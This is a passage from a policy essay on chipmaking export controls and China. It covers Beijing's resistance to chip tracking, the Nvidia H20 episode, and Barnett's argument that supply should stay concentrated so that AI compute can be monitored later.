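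These measures have not kept foreign machines or engineers in China. Both were in force when the American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC in October 2022. The measures are a bigger obstacle to monitoring, because a toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary would have to gather the information inside the country. In October 2025 China also barred its organisations from giving information to TechInsights, the firm whose teardown exposed the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors. TechInsights can still examine products it buys abroad.

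Beijing has objected most forcefully to the tracking of finished chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but the authorities discouraged companies from buying them. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American restrictions also contributed to the fall.

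Beijing had an obvious second motive, since every refused H20 left more of the market to Huawei. The episode still matters for the bargaining because Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government was prepared to do without them, and a threat to cut off supply works only if the government minds losing it. China's later objections have been less specific. When the Chinese embassy condemned the chip bills in July 2026, it accused Washington of disrupting supply chains but didn't mention tracking in the statement Chow quotes. China appears not to have run a comparable public campaign against ASML's remote connections to Chinese fabs, and it still has no good substitute for ASML's machines.

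### Should governments try to keep supply concentrated?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reason for controlling chipmaking machines. He worries that governments may one day want to restrain dangerous AI development but no longer be able to. To do so, they would need to track new AI chips, which would be much harder if many countries had advanced fabs, and the spread of fabs would be difficult to reverse. He therefore recommends export controls that keep advanced chipmaking in few places. At a minimum, he thinks governments should allow exports of the machines only to countries that would probably accept inspection later.

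This plan is attractive because nobody has to accept monitoring today. But it could help end the supplier concentration it is meant to preserve, because buyers can see that the concentration is meant to give others leverage over them. YMTC began replacing American machines because it expected controls, and every public threat to cut off supply gives other buyers the same reason to do so.

CSIS would answer that China will build its own machines whatever anyone promises, so threats do little harm there. CSIS is probably right about China's aims, though the YMTC case suggests that threats affect how quickly it does so. The objection is stronger for buyers outside China. Korean and European fabs have no large programme to replace American machines, and repeated threats could persuade their governments to start one.

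Barnett's plan for an international agreement requires that there be few fabs, so that inspectors can watch them all, while coercion through supply requires that there be few suppliers, all outside the buyer's control. If China learned to make every machine itself, foreign governments could no longer force SMIC to accept inspectors by threatening its supply. But SMIC would still have few advanced fabs, and inspectors could monitor them if Beijing agreed. Barnett expects any such agreement to depend on the United States and China, and cites the arms-control treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites.

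Both kinds of concentration would weaken if Chinese toolmakers began exporting advanced machines. Dozens of them compete at home on thin margins, so they have good reason to look for customers abroad. McGuire's proposal to make every fab choose between American and Chinese machines would keep Chinese toolmakers out of Taiwan and South Korea. But American and allied suppliers would have no leverage from the start over a country that chose Chinese machines.
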